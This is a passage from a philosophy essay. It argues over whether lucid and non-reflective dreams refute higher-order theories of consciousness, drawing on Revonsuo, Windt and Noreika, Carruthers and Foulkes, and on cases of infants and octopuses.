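Suppose researchers found a dreamer who saw a tiger while completely lacking a capacity that some theory of consciousness requires. A defender could still say that the theory is only about waking experience. Such a restriction can be reasonable, because things that share a name can differ in nature. Jade, for example, is the name of two different minerals, and a chemist who analysed only one and assumed the other was the same would be wrong. Similarly, perhaps waking experience consists partly in higher-order thought and dream experience doesn't.

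A theory of what experience *consists in* has to cover every experience. If the theory says experience consists in some capacity, such as self-reflection, and even one experience lacks it, then the capacity only usually accompanies experience, as fever usually accompanies flu. Dividing experience into two kinds, only one of which requires the capacity, needs a better justification than saving the theory. The division looks unnatural when a dream becomes lucid halfway through and the scene continues.

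The similarity between dreaming and waking also matters for Revonsuo's proposal to use the dreaming brain as a model system for studying consciousness. Jennifer Windt and Valdas Noreika warned in 2011 that this was premature, for reasons set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Dream researchers have no accepted definition of a dream, whereas biologists agree on what a fruit fly, a standard model organism, is. A laboratory may collect about five dream reports in a night, while someone who is awake can have hundreds of reportable visual experiences within minutes. Revonsuo thinks dreams can reproduce any waking experience, but Windt and Noreika think dreams tend to differ from waking life in important ways. They recommend comparing the two states instead of treating one as a model of the other.

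This caution is a bigger problem for Revonsuo than for Sebastián. Revonsuo uses dreaming as a model, and a model should be typical of what it represents. Sebastián needs only a counterexample, so one well-documented dream would be enough, however unusual. The differences between dreaming and waking still make it harder to explain what happens in a dream. When a dreamer isn't reflecting, her memory is also poor, her senses are mostly cut off and her brain chemistry has changed. If the tiger looked less detailed than a real one, we couldn't tell which of these was responsible.

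Generalising from dreamers to creatures that never reflect is much riskier. The woman is an adult who reflects every day when she is awake. Even if she completely lost the capacity to reflect for twenty minutes, this would show only that experience can continue without it, not that experience could have developed without it. Similarly, a pianist who learned from written music may still play after a stroke leaves her unable to read it, but this doesn't show that she would have learned the same pieces if she had never been able to read it.

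Carruthers's former theory suggests how experience might depend on learning. He thought that what a mental state represents depends partly on the systems that use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a device that turns camera images into patterns of touch on a blind person's back or tongue. At first people feel only a tickling, but if they can move the camera themselves, they eventually perceive objects in front of them. The device stimulates them just as before, but their brains have learned to use the sensations differently. Carruthers thought that perceptual states similarly come to have a subjective feel once the mindreading system has learned to interpret them as perceptual states.

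The woman learned this as a child, so on his theory she could experience the tiger without reflecting on it. A newborn baby presumably hasn't learned it yet, so the theory seems to imply that the baby has no experiences. According to an earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a well-known objection is that the theory may also have to deny that most animals have experiences. These implications may be a good reason to reject the theory, but the dreams of human adults don't provide one.

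Dreams would be a better test in very young children, who have had less time to learn to reflect. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from David Foulkes that dreaming develops gradually in childhood, together with visual and spatial skills, though other researchers have questioned this. If Foulkes is right, children too young to reflect may hardly dream, and they couldn't describe their dreams anyway. Octopuses can't describe their experiences at all, as *How to operationalise consciousness* points out. Someone who believes that octopuses have experiences can use human dreams to answer the objection that experience requires reflection at the time, but not the objection that only a creature that has learned to reflect can have experiences.
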